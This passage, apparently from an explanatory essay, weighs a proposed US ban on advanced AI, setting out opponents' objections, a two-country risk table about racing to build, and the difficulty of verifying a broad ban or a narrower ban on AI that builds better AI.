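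The bill's opponents also have serious arguments. Reason objected in a headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If so, people would lose tools they already use, and could miss out on medical treatments that better systems would have found. A ban would also give federal officials great power over a general-purpose technology. It would not bind China or any other country, so it might only change who builds the system first.

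How serious that last objection is depends on what the rivals want. Suppose two countries can each build a system that carries a 5% risk of disaster for both:

| | Rival refuses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Country refuses** | No risk | 5% risk, and the rival is ahead |
| **Country builds** | 5% risk, and the country is ahead | About 10% risk, and neither is ahead |

If both governments would accept a 5% risk to get ahead, each will build regardless of what the other does, and they will end up with the 10% risk. An agreement between them would need inspections and heavy penalties, because each side would gain by cheating. But perhaps neither government thinks being ahead is worth a 5% risk, and each would build only for fear of being left behind. Then both would be glad to refuse as long as they could check on each other, and an American ban might be a useful first move. I suspect many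 people who argue about a ban disagree about which of these descriptions fits the United States and China. People also disagree about the 5% figure, and someone who puts the risk at one in a million has no reason to give anything up.

Some activities would be easier to check than others, just as Amish churches found power lines easier to police than mobile phones. A data centre large enough to train the most advanced systems is hard to hide because it needs a huge building and a great deal of power. But a finished model is only a file, which somebody can copy and run elsewhere.

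In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority for the next Congress. It would allow far more of today's uses of AI, which answers much of Reason's objection. But it would be harder to check from outside, because the work happens on a company's own computers and may look like ordinary programming. Inspectors would probably have to work inside the companies, with access to their records and staff, and China would have to admit them too.
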